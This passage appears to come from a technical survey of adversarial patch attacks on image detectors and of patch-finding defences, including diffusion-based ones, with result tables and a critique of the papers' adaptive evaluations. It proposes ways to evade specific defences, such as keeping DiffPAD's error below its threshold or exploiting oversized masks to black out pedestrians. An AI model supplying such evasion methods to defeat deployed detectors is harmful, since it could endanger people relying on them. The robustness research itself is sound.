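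Randomization is more useful on video, because the defence can make a new random draw for every frame. A patch that beats only one of two woodpeckers would escape five independent draws about 3% of the time. Wu and colleagues' AdROD also redraws its detectors for every frame. An attacker who needs to succeed on only one photograph, and can try repeatedly, is much more likely to succeed.

An attacker could also try to push the hidden person's score below 0.05, so that the defence has no trace to find. Feng and colleagues tried this on 40 images, enlarging the patch by 10% each time the optimization failed. The average patch grew almost fivefold, from 11,275 to 53,913 pixels, or from 22% to 105% of the object's area. At that size, the patch hides the person mostly by covering them. There seems to be a real trade-off between how thoroughly a patch hides a person and how small it can be. The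 attack ran for up to 10,000 steps at each size, but Feng and colleagues used only one optimizer and mention no restarts at a given size, so a better attack might need less area.

### Small patches with matching texture

An attacker who doesn't have the finder's weights can let V describe the patch's appearance instead. Zhu, Su and colleagues (2021), in *You Cannot Easily Catch Me*, began with the observation that ordinary patches are easy to spot. ResNet-18, a small classifier, could tell patched images from clean ones about 90% of the time after training on a few hundred pairs. Their Low-Detectable Adversarial Patch, LDAP, minimizes

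L_attack + λ₁L_area + λ₂L_texture

where L_area is the total area of the patch and L_texture the size of the change to the picture inside it. The patch consists of up to ten soft-edged rectangles that the optimizer can move, resize and recolour. Both weights rise slightly after each of 2,000 steps, so the attacker doesn't have to find one setting that suits every image.

To hide people in COCO images from Faster R-CNN, LDAP changed an average of 9.4% of the person's area, compared with 18.6% for an ordinary patch in the middle of the person. ResNet-18 distinguished LDAP images from clean ones 73.1% of the time, compared with 87.5% for the ordinary patch (guessing would give 50%). The figures were 62.5% and 75.0% with YOLOv3 as the target, but nearly the same with SSD, at 76.6% and 78.4%. Covering a small area was not enough by itself to avoid detection, since ResNet-18 spotted an attack that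 spread seven patterns over the body 89.8% of the time, even though it covered only 10.1% of the person.

Zhu and colleagues trained a separate ResNet-18 for each attack, on images from that attack. The finder tested on LDAP was therefore trained on LDAP patches, an advantage that a real defender might not have. It was otherwise a weak finder, because it gave one yes-or-no answer for the whole image and learned from one label per image, whereas a patch segmenter learns from a label for every pixel. Its 73% accuracy is therefore weak evidence of how well Segment and Complete or PatchZero would find the same patches.

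When Zhu and colleagues removed the texture penalty but kept the same rectangles, ResNet-18's accuracy on the Faster R-CNN attack rose from 73% to 85%, while the attack's success rate stayed at 63.6%. Matching the texture therefore did not make the attack less successful in those rectangles, although an attack without the penalty might have succeeded with smaller ones.

### A dog that hides a person

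In *AdvLogo*, Miao, Li and colleagues (2024) restricted the patch to pictures that a diffusion model can generate. Such a model turns random noise into an image over many small denoising steps, guided by a text prompt. They kept the prompt fixed at "a dog, 8k" and adjusted the starting noise and a second input, which normally represents an empty prompt, to lower the detector's confidence. There is no penalty term. Instead, a limit on how far the noise can move takes the place of λ and helps keep the result looking like a dog.

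They tested one finder, Segment and Complete, and optimized the patches against the object detector alone. For each of seven detectors, they made one AdvLogo patch and one ordinary patch and placed them on the people in INRIA photographs. They measured mAP against the detector's own output on clean images, so a clean image scores 100. When they tested each patch on the six detectors it was not made for, Segment and Complete raised the average mAP by 3.0 to 19.4 points for ordinary patches but by at most 1.2 points for AdvLogo patches. The next table gives the mAP with Segment and Complete in place, where a lower number means a more successful attack.

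| Patch optimized on | Same detector, ordinary patch | Same detector, AdvLogo | Other six, ordinary patch | Other six, AdvLogo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv2 | 12.7 | 38.0 | 44.7 | 44.7 |
| YOLOv3 | 31.7 | 43.0 | 63.0 | 46.8 |
| YOLOv4 | 30.8 | 33.0 | 52.1 | 49.6 |
| YOLOv4-tiny | 27.0 | 23.0 | 66.7 | 45.6 |
| YOLOv5 | 16.1 | 18.3 | 54.4 | 40.8 |
| Faster R-CNN | 20.3 | 39.7 | 48.2 | 56.1 |
| SSD | 19.4 | 48.0 | 58.3 | 54.6 |

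Miao and colleagues conclude that AdvLogo is the more robust attack, and the table mostly supports this for patches that have to work on unfamiliar detectors. But an attacker who has the detector's weights would do better with the ordinary patch in six cases out of seven, even after Segment and Complete has been applied.

This is partly because Segment and Complete also did badly against ordinary patches. It raised YOLOv2's mAP only from 5.7 to 12.7 on patches made for that detector. This may be because many of the photographs show several people, each with a patch, and shape completion can fail when an image contains more than one patch. Segment and Complete missed many of the undisguised patches, so the experiment is a poor test of the disguise.

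The disguised patch is also less effective than an ordinary one. AdvLogo lowers YOLOv2's mAP from 100 to 37.6, while the ordinary patch lowers it to 5.7. An unoptimized dog picture lowers it to 67.5 simply by covering part of each person. The 32-point gap between AdvLogo and the ordinary patch may not be due entirely to the need to look like a dog, because Miao and colleagues compute only an approximate gradient, treating the model's noise predictions as constant in all but the first of the 20 denoising steps. An exact gradient would take far more computation but might find dog pictures that lower mAP further.

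### Nearly invisible patches

Dutta and Zhang (2025), in *IAP*, attacked image classifiers with patches that people can hardly see. Their objective has the joint form, here as a quantity to minimize:

w₁ · L(target class) − w₂ · L(true class) + w₃ · D

D sums the pixel changes, giving more weight to those in smooth areas, where the eye notices them most. The attack places the patch on busy texture in an area that strongly influences the classifier's output, and the patch starts as the picture's own pixels. Each step scales a pixel's red, green and blue values by the same factor, so the pixel becomes lighter or darker but keeps its hue.

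The patches measured 84 by 84 pixels, 14% of a 224-by-224 image. In a study, 28 participants picked out the attacked image in 4.2% of the pairs. They picked it out in 94.5% of the pairs for a comparison attack that could change each pixel value by at most 16 on a scale of 0 to 255. Dutta and Zhang then put six defences in front of the classifier ResNet-50, including Segment and Complete and Hayes's Digital Watermarking. The table shows how often the classifier output "toaster", the attacker's target label.

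| Attack | No defence | Segment and Complete | Digital Watermarking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' patch | 99.1% | 2.7% | 1.4% |
| LaVAN | 100.0% | 3.8% | 54.0% |
| Noise of at most 16 out of 255 | 97.8% | 11.6% | 79.0% |
| IAP | 99.5% | 100% | 89.8% |

IAP got past Segment and Complete every time, although Dutta and Zhang had made the patches without using any defence. The noise limited to small changes usually failed, so small changes alone are not enough to fool the segmenter. IAP does not limit the size of its changes and puts large ones where the picture's texture hides them. Digital Watermarking relies on the most influential pixels lying in the patch, but on ResNet-50 the point of greatest attention lay outside the patch in 54% of the IAP images.

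The artificial-looking patches used in self-adversarial training left this kind of gap. Liu and colleagues' adaptive attack barely lowered their defence's score, whereas here an attack designed without knowledge of the defence defeats it completely. The two results are not directly comparable, because the first concerns an object detector and the second a classifier, and the patches differ in size. A 100-by-100 patch covers only 4% of a 500-by-500 image, and IAP works less well in small areas. Without a defence, its success rate on Swin Transformer Base, a newer kind of classifier, fell from 99.4% when the patch covered 14% of the image to 90.7% at 4% and 72.2% at 2%. The patches also became easier to see as they shrank. Dutta and Zhang tested Segment and Complete only with the largest size, and neither they nor Miao and colleagues tested PatchZero.

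Their other experiments show how easily one can mistake weak optimization for a trade-off between success and visibility. They measured visibility with LPIPS, which compares two images through the internal features of a neural network and is 0 for identical images. Raising w₃ from 0 to 13 had almost no effect, as success stayed between 98.8% and 99.1% and LPIPS between 0.108 and 0.111. But when they replaced their update rule with Adam, a standard optimizer, success rose from 99.4% to 100% and LPIPS rose from 0.07 to 0.66. A researcher who had used only Adam might have concluded that a successful patch has to be conspicuous. When the patch can cover 14% of the image, their better update rule removes nearly all of the conflict. Some of it returns in smaller areas, although these figures don't show how much an even better rule would remove.

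### Using the mask as a weapon

An attacker can also let the defence find the patch and then exploit the masking. The mask might cover an unrelated object, or the protected model might misread the masked area. An attack on the whole pipeline already covers both cases, because the final loss rises whether the patch or the mask makes the detector miss a pedestrian. However, the attack can find such masks only if its approximate gradient leads to them.

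An attacker may not need a gradient against Segment and Complete. Shape completion expands a perfect mask of a strip 200 pixels wide and 50 high to four times its area, so the mask extends 75 pixels above and below the strip. In a picture 500 pixels high, this can black out much of a pedestrian just above or below the strip. The joint objective then changes sign, since the attacker wants the finder to be as confident as possible.

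This follows from the published formulas, but Liu and colleagues did not test it as an attack. Their tests put patches at random locations, where an oversized mask often covers only background. An attacker would put the strip next to the target object. The defence could limit the damage by letting the mask extend only slightly beyond the marked pixels, but it would then lose the guarantee for square patches that the segmenter only partly detects.

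Because the detector mistook the defence's black squares for televisions, an attacker might be able to make it report a false object. The attacker could put a conspicuous patch where a dark rectangle would look plausible, such as on a living-room wall. The defence would black out the patch, and the detector could take the result for a television. In Liu and colleagues' experiments, the patches were aimed at general damage and these misreadings were side effects, so how often an attacker could cause them on purpose is unknown.

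Liu and colleagues suggest fine-tuning the detector on images with random black blocks. This should reduce false detections of televisions, but it cannot restore a pedestrian whom the mask has covered. Liu and colleagues also note that a faint patch leaves some of the original picture visible, so blacking it out destroys information. For such patches, they propose reconstructing the content instead.

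## Defences that use diffusion models

Reconstructing what lies under a patch requires a model that can paint plausible content. Diffusion models do this well, and three defences published since 2023 also use them to find the patch. A diffusion model learns to undo noise. During training, a program mixes a clean picture x₀ with random noise ε:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

As t rises, ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 and noise replaces the picture. A network learns to predict ε from x_t. Solving the equation for x₀ with this prediction gives a blurry estimate of the picture in one step, and removing the noise in many small steps gives a sharp one. The process produces a new picture when it starts from pure noise, and a redrawn version of a photograph when it starts from that photograph with some noise added. The redrawn version differs slightly on every run because the noise is random.

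DiffPure, a defence from 2022, redraws the whole image in this way to remove faint perturbations. Kang, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *DIFFender*, tried it on patches and found no noise ratio (on a scale from 0 to 1) that worked. At 0.15 and 0.5 the patch survived, and at 0.7 and 0.9 the picture lost its structure. But they noticed a useful difference at about 0.5, where the model reproduced the rest of the picture well but altered the patch area without cleaning it.

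### Finding the patch by redrawing the picture

DIFFender locates the patch by comparing two estimates of the clean picture. It adds noise at a ratio of 0.5 and makes each estimate in a single step, one with a text prompt such as "adversarial" and the other with an empty prompt. The estimates are nearly the same on ordinary content but differ over the patch. DIFFender averages three such differences, applies a threshold to get a mask, and smooths and slightly enlarges it. Stable Diffusion, a public image generator, then repaints the masked area using the full series of denoising steps.

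Kang and colleagues also replaced the words of each prompt with 16 adjustable vectors, which they tuned on eight attacked images. The tuning loss combines the error in the mask, the pixel difference between the repaired and clean pictures, and the difference between the two pictures' features inside a classifier. On Inception v3, accuracy under an adaptive version of Brown and colleagues' patch was 76.4% with empty prompts and 88.3% with tuned ones.

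*Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (Wei, Kang and colleagues, 2024) extended DIFFender to infrared cameras by adding a learned prompt token for infrared images. Two published infrared attacks hid pedestrians from YOLOv3 in 84.4% and 89.1% of images without a defence, and in 14.8% and 10.2% with DIFFender. The defence also made the detector miss pedestrians in 7.0% of clean images.

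Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *DiffPAD*, enlarge the reconstruction error on purpose. Their defence shrinks the image to a quarter of its width and height, and a diffusion model restores the original resolution in 20 network evaluations. Fine noise in a patch does not survive the shrinking, so the restored patch differs sharply from the original. If e is the mean squared error over the whole image, the defence sets a threshold

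τ = 0.066 · e + 14.90

and counts the pixels whose error exceeds τ. The count serves as an estimate of the patch's area. A square window of that area then slides over the image, and the defence masks the position containing the most pixels with an error above a fixed value of 9. Another 20 evaluations repaint the square. An error of 300, for example, gives a threshold of 34.7. If e is below 62, DiffPAD treats the image as clean and leaves it alone.

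Fu and colleagues support the linear rule with a theorem. If the patch has |A| pixels and ε limits how far each can change, the distance between the attacked image and its restoration is at most 2ε|A| plus terms that don't depend on the patch. This is an upper limit, so an attacker may still find a patch with a small restoration error. It is also looser than necessary, because changing |A| pixels by at most ε each moves the image by at most ε√|A|. Their experiment supports the rule better. They searched for the best threshold in sets of 25 attacked images, with patches covering 3%, 5% and 7% of the picture, and found that this threshold was roughly linear in e.

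*DISPATCH* (Ma, Aldeen and colleagues, 2025) redraws the entire image. It divides the image into a checkerboard of 32 by 32 squares. A diffusion model paints the black squares using the white ones as context, then the white squares using the black ones, with five denoising steps each time. The defence joins the two redrawn halves and measures how much each pixel's colour has changed. It then uses k-means clustering to separate the pixels that changed little from those that changed a lot, and replaces those that changed a lot with the redrawn content.

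Clustering always produces two groups, so DisPatch replaces part of every image, including clean ones. This seems harmless when the redrawing is good. YOLOv3's mAP on clean INRIA photographs was 93.4 with DisPatch and 91.0 without it. Ma and colleagues suggest that the redrawn content resembles the detector's training images more closely than the original content does, since the diffusion model and the detector were both trained on COCO.

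However, the checkerboard leaves parts of a large patch visible, and patterns in those parts can influence the fill. DisPatch works on images of 512 by 512 pixels, so each square is 16 pixels wide. A patch 100 pixels wide covers many squares, and about half of it stays visible to the model while the model paints the other half. Ma and colleagues note that patch-like patterns sometimes remain in the output, although they say these no longer affect the detector.

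### The adaptive attacks in the original papers

All three defences depend on the diffusion model reproducing ordinary content better than patches. An adaptive attacker therefore looks for a patch that the diffusion model reproduces faithfully and that still fools the protected model. A good search would compute gradients through the denoising steps and average them over many draws of the noise.

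| | DIFFender | DiffPAD | DisPatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient through the defence | BPDA, with the straight-through estimator for the mask's threshold | BPDA, treating the whole defence as the identity | Penalty on the redrawing error, route through the diffusion model not specified |
| Denoising steps in the defence | 1 to find the patch, a full series to repaint it | 20 to find, 20 to repaint | 5 for each half of the checkerboard |
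| Random runs averaged at each attack step | Several, number not specified | None described | None described |
| Attack steps | 100 | 100 | 5,000 |
| Images | 512 from ImageNet | 512 from ImageNet | 288 from INRIA |

The next table gives accuracy on Inception v3, in percent, under the adaptive attacks on classifiers. Kang and colleagues used only images that the undefended classifier labelled correctly. Fu and colleagues followed the same procedure with their own sample of images and copied the other defences' scores from the DIFFender paper.

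| Defence | Brown and colleagues' patch | LaVAN | Clean images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.0 | 8.2 | 100.0 |
| DiffPure | 10.5 | 15.2 | 65.2 |
| Segment and Complete | 84.2 | 65.2 | 92.8 |
| DIFFender | 88.3 | 71.9 | 91.4 |
| DiffPAD | 90.0 | 88.3 | 94.1 |

DiffPAD's lead of 16.4 points over DIFFender on LaVAN may be due more to the attack than to the defence. Substituting the identity for the defence when computing the gradient is reasonable if the repaired image resembles the attacked one, as it does with DiffPure, which leaves most of the patch in place. If DiffPAD has found the patch and painted over it, the gradient shows how to change the repainted pixels, and there is no particular reason why the same changes would improve the original patch. The gradient also gives the attacker no information about how to avoid detection. Fu and colleagues ran this attack for 100 steps, compared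 with 500 for the standard attacks that ignored the defence.

The DIFFender attack was more elaborate, but its results suggest that it was also weak. On the classifier Swin-S, accuracy with DIFFender was 93.8% on clean images (480 of 512) and 94.5% under the adaptive attack (484 of 512). An attacker can always leave an image unchanged by using its own pixels as the patch, so a competent attack should not raise accuracy except by chance. In a version of DIFFender that fills the mask with black, the attack raised accuracy from 88.7% to 92.2%, a difference of 18 images. Possibly the defence sometimes masks ordinary content when there is no patch, and a conspicuous patch draws the mask away from that content.

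Another sign comes from an attack that searches for the best place to put a realistic sticker and does not adapt to the defence. Against the undefended Inception v3, this attack is much weaker than Brown and colleagues' patch, leaving accuracy at 39.8% instead of 0.0%. Against DIFFender, the sticker is the stronger attack, leaving accuracy at 53.5%, compared with 88.3% for the adaptive patch. The sticker attacker's choice of location may explain part of this reversal. Still, an attacker who can set every pixel could also print a sticker, and so could probably reduce accuracy well below 88.3%.

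### DisPatch and the conflict between hiding and harming

Ma and colleagues gave evasion its own term in the attack. Their attacker minimizes

L_attack + α · L_DisPatch

where L_attack is low when the undefended detector misses people, and L_DisPatch is the average colour difference between the patch and its redrawn version. They attacked YOLOv3 with an ordinary noisy patch and with a naturalistic patch, one constrained to look like a picture of something familiar. The table gives mAP at an IoU of 0.5.

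| Patch | Defence | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 49.8 | 76.1 | 80.2 | 85.7 |
| Ordinary | DisPatch | 90.3 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 90.4 |
| Naturalistic | None | 70.7 | 76.5 | 80.8 | 82.6 |
| Naturalistic | DisPatch | 84.0 | 84.5 | 86.4 | 86.8 |

As the weight on evasion rises, the patch does less harm to the undefended detector. With DisPatch in place, the mAP stays above 90 for ordinary patches and between 84 and 87 for naturalistic ones. In example pictures, DisPatch marked less of the patches made with higher weights, which shows that they were harder to find. Ma and colleagues also computed the inner product of the two losses' gradients during the attack. It was negative almost throughout, so a small step to reduce one loss tended to increase the other. Neither loss had settled after 5,000 iterations. They conclude that evading DisPatch and harming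 the detector are largely contradictory goals.

The inner product is weaker evidence than it appears. Suppose the attacker finds the best possible patch for a given α, and ignore pixels that have reached their limits. The combined gradient is then zero:

∇L_attack + α∇L_DisPatch = 0

so the inner product of the two gradients equals −α‖∇L_DisPatch‖², which is negative unless both gradients vanish. Even an attack that had found a harmful and well-hidden patch would therefore normally show opposed gradients at the end. The sign shows that a local trade-off exists, but not how much harm a hidden patch can do. The failure to settle suggests that the optimizer had not found the best compromise.

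Ma and colleagues also tested no weight α between 0 and 0.5, where a moderately hidden patch might still be harmful. The undefended detector scores 91.0 on clean images, and the ordinary patch lowers that score by 41.2 points at α = 0 but by only 14.9 at α = 0.5. None of the adaptive patches harmed the defended detector more than the non-adaptive patch did. Tramèr and colleagues treat near-equal results like these as a warning that an adaptive attack has failed.

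The attack never optimizes the defended detector's loss, so it cannot exploit a partial mask or harmful patterns in the redrawn squares. Its effectiveness also depends on how the gradient of L_DisPatch is computed. If the attacker holds the redrawn patch constant, the penalty pulls the patch towards the natural-looking content the model painted, which would explain why the patch becomes harmless. With a full gradient, the attacker could also adjust the visible squares so that the model paints the hidden ones as the attacker wants. Ma and colleagues do not say which gradient they used.

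Naturalistic patches are closer than ordinary patches are to what a diffusion model would generate. At α = 0, DisPatch recovered 98% of the mAP that YOLOv3 lost to the ordinary patch but only 66% of what it lost to the naturalistic one. This fits the concern that content the model can reproduce is harder to find.

### Gradients through the denoising steps

Researchers have studied the missing gradients in detail for purification, where the diffusion model cleans the whole image without a mask. The attacks in these studies change every pixel slightly, on CIFAR-10 usually by at most 8 on a scale of 0 to 255.

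In principle, the attacker can differentiate through diffusion exactly, since each denoising step is an ordinary network. The obstacle is memory, because backpropagation needs the intermediate results of every layer, and a process with hundreds of steps contains thousands of layers. The DiffPure paper used the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second differential equation and needs little memory. Other work used BPDA and skipped the diffusion model when computing gradients.

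Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, replaced these with a shorter process that removes the same total amount of noise in fewer, larger steps. The attacker backpropagates through this shorter process to get an approximate gradient, while the defence still uses the full process. Lee and Kim ran PGD for 200 steps and averaged over 20 random runs. The table shows percentage accuracy on 512 CIFAR-10 images. DISCO is a purifier that does not use diffusion.

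| Defence | BPDA | Direct gradient through the defence or a shorter version of it |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.9 | 33.5 |
| DiffPure | 81.5 | 46.8 |
| GDMP | 75.6 | 24.1 |
| DISCO | 47.2 | 0.0 |

The adjoint method, which is exact in theory, had left DiffPure at 74.4%. Lee and Kim attribute the gap to errors in its numerical solver. Even with the better gradient, AutoAttack, a widely used set of standard attacks, left DiffPure at 63.6%, nearly 17 points higher than PGD did.

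*DiffAttack* (Kang, Song and Li, 2023; not the Kang who worked on DIFFender) removed the memory problem by storing only the pictures passed between denoising steps. To compute the gradient, it works backwards through the steps, rerunning each one, computing the gradient through it and discarding the intermediate results before moving on. Memory use stays almost constant up to 1,000 steps. A gradient that passes through thousands of layers can shrink to nothing or grow out of control, so *DiffAttack* also adds a loss at intermediate steps that pushes the partly denoised picture away from the noised picture at the same stage. It reduced DiffPure's accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 46.9%, compared with 70.6% under the adjoint attack. On ImageNet, with a tighter limit on the perturbation, accuracy was 28.1%, compared with 40.9% under the adjoint attack.

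*DiffBreak* (Kassis, Hengartner and Yu, 2024) found several mistakes in the code of earlier attacks whose gradients were supposed to be exact. A rounding difference could make the backward pass call the network at slightly different time steps from the forward pass. For defences that steer the denoising with the input image, the code ignored part of the input's influence. With corrected gradients, ordinary attacks beat methods designed for diffusion, including DiffAttack. Kassis and colleagues argue that the extra losses in those methods distract from the main objective. A plain gradient attack already makes the diffusion model produce harmful pictures, because the model is itself a network with weaknesses.

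A long computation does not in itself make purification robust. Purification looked robust largely because attackers lacked a usable gradient (gradient masking), and roughly half of the apparent robustness disappeared when they computed one. *ADBM* (2024) reports that when DiffPure used a sampling method called DDIM, running fewer denoising steps did not significantly reduce its robustness to a full-gradient attack. With DDPM, which adds fresh noise at every step, running fewer steps reduced both clean accuracy and robustness.

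### Averaging over random runs

Randomness creates a separate difficulty. A gradient from one run tells the attacker how to beat that run's noise, and the next run uses different noise. The standard remedy, Expectation over Transformation, averages N runs at each step:

g = (1/N) Σ_n ∇L(f(P(x; ε_n)), y)

Here P is the purifier and ε_n the noise in run n. The random error in g shrinks in proportion to 1/√N, so 20 runs reduce it to 22% of its single-run size and 128 runs to 9%. Kassis and colleagues used up to 128 runs in parallel on CIFAR-10. In *DiffHammer*, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2024) warn that averaging can also weaken an attack when different runs require incompatible changes, and they concentrate on the runs that are easiest to fool. Kassis and colleagues instead attribute much of the earlier difficulty to faulty gradients.

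The number of runs also affects the score. Most papers test the final attacked image once, but if a defence withstands an image in 90% of runs, an attacker who can submit it ten times succeeds with probability 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. Kassis and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the defence failed in any of several runs, and robust accuracy fell below 17.19%. This figure is not directly comparable with Lee and Kim's 46.8%, which averages over runs. A majority vote over many purified copies restored some robustness, but even with the vote, accuracy fell to nearly zero when the group switched to low-frequency perturbations, which change neighbouring pixels together. Those perturbations obey a limit on visible difference instead of a fixed limit per pixel, so the attacker had more freedom.

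*TARO* (2026) repeated the low-frequency attack on CIFAR-10 with 20 random runs and 100 steps. Both a recent version of DiffPure and a purifier that denoises in one step scored 0.0%. The paper's own defence did substantially better, but its authors ran the test themselves, on only 64 images, repeated three times.

### From purifiers to patch finders

No published work appears to have applied these stronger attacks to DIFFender, DiffPAD or DisPatch. The drops in the purification results can't be assumed to apply to these defences, because a patch attacker can change a small area without limit and must also deal with a mask. But the adaptive scores for DIFFender and DiffPAD also come from BPDA, which overestimated DiffPure's robustness by 35 points.

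Kang and colleagues attribute some of DIFFender's resistance to adaptive attacks to its randomness, particularly in the many steps that repaint the patch. Their comparison gives little support for this. On Inception v3, repainting the patch instead of filling it with black raised accuracy by 5.1 points on clean images, 4.3 under the adaptive version of Brown and colleagues' patch and 5.1 under adaptive LaVAN. If randomness were stopping the attacker, the gain should be larger under attack. Restoring lost picture content explains the results just as well.

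Randomness in a finder probably gives little protection, because the mask has to come out in nearly the same place on every run for the defence to work reliably against ordinary patches. DIFFender averages three differences to keep the mask stable, and DisPatch smooths its map of differences. This stability also gives the attacker a stable target. The repainting can vary more, but if the mask covers the whole patch and the model uses only the surroundings, the patch has no influence on the repainting anyway.

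The computing time needed to attack these defences is less of an obstacle for an attacker than for researchers. DiffPAD takes 2.45 seconds per image, compared with 0.27 for Segment and Complete. An attack with 200 steps and 20 random runs would need 4,000 passes, or 2.7 hours per image, not counting the time to compute gradients. Attacking 512 images one after another would take 58 days, but someone who needs only one patch can wait 2.7 hours. DisPatch takes 0.32 seconds per image, so the same number of passes would take 21 minutes.

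An attacker can also leave the repainting, which takes the most computation, out of the gradient, because a patch that goes unnoticed is never repainted. *Demystifying Adversarial Robustness in Diffusion Models* (2025) names the computation needed for full gradients, along with randomness, as a main difficulty in testing purifiers, which, unlike these defences, pass every image through the whole denoising process. For DIFFender, the attacker could use the joint objective L(h(x′), y) − λV(x′), where the visibility V is the average difference between the prompted and unprompted estimates over the patch. Computing V takes six one-step estimates and involves no threshold that would block the gradient. For DiffPAD, V would be the restoration error e, and the defence does nothing if the attacker keeps e below 62. A coarse, low-frequency patch seems a promising starting point, because its pattern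 would survive the fourfold shrinking.

It is unknown whether such patches can still do enough harm, and DisPatch's table suggests some trade-off. Miao and colleagues' AdvLogo patches would be a good test even without new gradients, because they come from a diffusion model and so consist of the kind of content these finders are likely to reproduce.

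## Tests on unseen shapes, sizes and attack methods

A segmenter may learn only what its training patches look like, in which case it will miss patches that look different, or it may learn something that all harmful patches share. Transfer tests are meant to show which it has learned, by using test patches that differ from the training patches in shape, size or method of construction. Segmenters handle new outlines and sizes well but new textures badly, and the papers that introduced the defences mostly varied the outline, the size or the details of the optimizer.

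### New outlines and sizes

Liu and colleagues trained Segment and Complete's segmenter on square patches of 100 by 100 pixels, then tested the defence against adaptive attacks using circles, rectangles, diamonds, triangles and ellipses. Each shape had about the same area as a square with sides of 50, 75, 100 or 125 pixels. For these shapes, the defence removed the union of the segmenter's mask and the completed mask. They give the results only as a graph and describe the defence as strongly robust to all five shapes.

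Size made little difference either. On COCO, the defended detector's mAP was 43.6 against 75-pixel squares, 44.0 at the training size and 39.2 against 125-pixel squares. Without completion, the scores were 41.5, 40.5 and 36.6, so the segmenter alone can handle the change in size. A larger patch hides more of the scene, which lowers the best achievable score and may explain much of the drop at 125 pixels. The full defence had an advantage, though, because every size tested was on completion's list of permitted sizes.

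One would expect these results from a network that judges each pixel by its surroundings, because the middle of a noisy circle looks just like the middle of a noisy square. Liu and colleagues changed the outline but kept the attack method and the unlimited pixel values, so the texture presumably stayed much the same. Their shapes were also all compact. Segment and Complete did much worse on the spectacle frames in the RADAP tests and the rectangular patches in the AdROD tests, where more than the outline changed.

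Xu and colleagues trained a version of PatchZero only on square patches, then tested it on diamonds, octagons and rectangles from the Dynamic APRICOT dataset. The attack lowered Faster R-CNN's mAP from 27.33 to 0 without a defence and to 20.67 with PatchZero. They report one score for the three shapes together and no score for a perfect mask, so the remaining loss of 6.66 points could be due to patch pixels that the segmenter missed or to objects that the patch covered. They describe the attack as ordinary PGD with 100 steps and don't mention computing gradients through the segmenter.

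### New attack methods

The two other attack methods that Liu and colleagues tried, DPatch and MIM, left the defended mAP above 40 on COCO and at 21 or more on xView. But both methods are similar to PGD and produced similar results, so they are a weak test of how the defense handles a variety of attacks. MIM takes the same kind of steps as PGD, but adds each new gradient to a running total of the earlier ones, which smooths the optimization. On undefended COCO images, it lowered the mAP to 20.1, 14.2 and 10.5 for the three patch sizes, compared with 19.8, 14.4 and 9.9 for PGD. DPatch also followed the detector's gradient for 200 steps. With SSD as the protected detector and 100-pixel patches, the defended mAP was 38.8 under PGD, 39.1 under DPatch and 38.5 under MIM.

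The patches' appearance changed more in the xView tests with faint patches. The defence did worse in these tests, even though the attack's search was less thorough than in the main attack. Liu and colleagues limited each pixel's change to ε and used 200 steps of ε/200, so a pixel could reach its limit only if every step moved it in the same direction. They suggest also training the segmenter on faint patches, but report no results for this.

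Xu and colleagues trained a separate segmenter on each of three attacks and tested each one on all three. The attacks were not designed to evade the segmenter. The table gives accuracy on ImageNet, in percent.

| Segmenter trained on | Tested on PGD | Tested on AutoPGD | Tested on Carlini–Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 81.07 | 80.18 | 71.67 |
| AutoPGD | 81.07 | 81.13 | 66.97 |
| Carlini–Wagner | 80.71 | 80.72 | 77.41 |

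PGD and AutoPGD are nearly interchangeable, as expected of two versions of the same method. The Carlini–Wagner attack is the weakest of the three without a defence, leaving accuracy at 49.57%, but its patches are the hardest to find. A perfect mask would restore accuracy to 81.37%. The segmenter trained on AutoPGD patches recovers only 55% of the accuracy lost to Carlini–Wagner patches, whereas the one trained on Carlini–Wagner patches recovers 99% of the much larger loss from PGD. Xu and colleagues explain that PGD and AutoPGD patches have high pixel values and stand out from natural images, so a network that has learned to find subtle patches can also find obvious ones. The poorer transfer from obvious to subtle patches is a drawback because most training patches are obvious. Xu and colleagues also report that PatchZero missed a patch with a texture similar to the background.

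### Patches that look like pictures

Naturalistic patches, such as the AdvLogo dogs, are a bigger change. *PAD* tested five defences against eleven patches on the 288 test photographs of the INRIA pedestrian set. Two patches were plain noise, three were printable patches not designed to look natural, and six were naturalistic patches from an image generator. The following scores are mAP for Faster R-CNN, averaged over the patches of each kind. The clean score is 96.1.

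| Defence | Noise | Printable | Natural-looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 55.9 | 65.2 |
| Local Gradients Smoothing | 96.0 | 78.3 | 70.4 |
| Segment and Complete | 96.2 | 82.7 | 66.4 |
| Jedi | 94.2 | 63.0 | 67.5 |
| PAD | 96.3 | 87.1 | 83.5 |

Segment and Complete repairs almost all the damage from noise patches but almost none from natural-looking ones. The same paper counts a patch as found when the mask covers at least half of it. By that measure, Segment and Complete found every noise patch, 36% of the printable patches and 6% of the natural-looking ones. Most of the natural-looking patches it found were of a single design, and it found less than 1.4% of the patches of each of the other five designs. The attacker hadn't tried to fool the segmenter, but most of the natural-looking patches evaded it just by looking like pictures.

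A finder can do worse on new patches even when they were made with the same attack method. Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, tested classifiers that only say whether an image contains a patch, without locating it. They took ten patches from one published collection, all optimized against the same three networks. They trained on 1,200 clean images and 1,200 images with one of the patches, then tested on other images with either that patch or the remaining nine. On COCO, the best classifier using features from the network VGG16 was right 99.3% of the time on the patch it was trained on. On new patches, the best combination of features and classifier used a vision transformer's features and averaged 79.9% (guessing would give 50%). On ImageNet, the corresponding figures were 99.0% and 76.9%.

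With the transformer's features and the best classifier, accuracy on unseen COCO patches ranged from 73% to 86%, depending on the training patch. Standard ways of varying the training images, such as cutting out squares or changing colours, hardly helped. Segment and Complete and PatchZero trained on thousands of different patches, so training on a single patch is a harsher test. But the experiment confirms that near-perfect accuracy on familiar patches does not reliably predict accuracy on new ones. Kumar and Agarwal did not attack their classifiers.

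### Broader training data

If a finder learns the look of its training patches, one remedy is to train it on more varied patches. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), who are not the group behind AdROD, assembled the GAP dataset for this purpose in *NAPGuard*. It contains 9,266 images with 25 patches from eight attack methods, and 15 of the patches are naturalistic. A later benchmark by Zheng and colleagues has 94 types of patches in 94,000 images.

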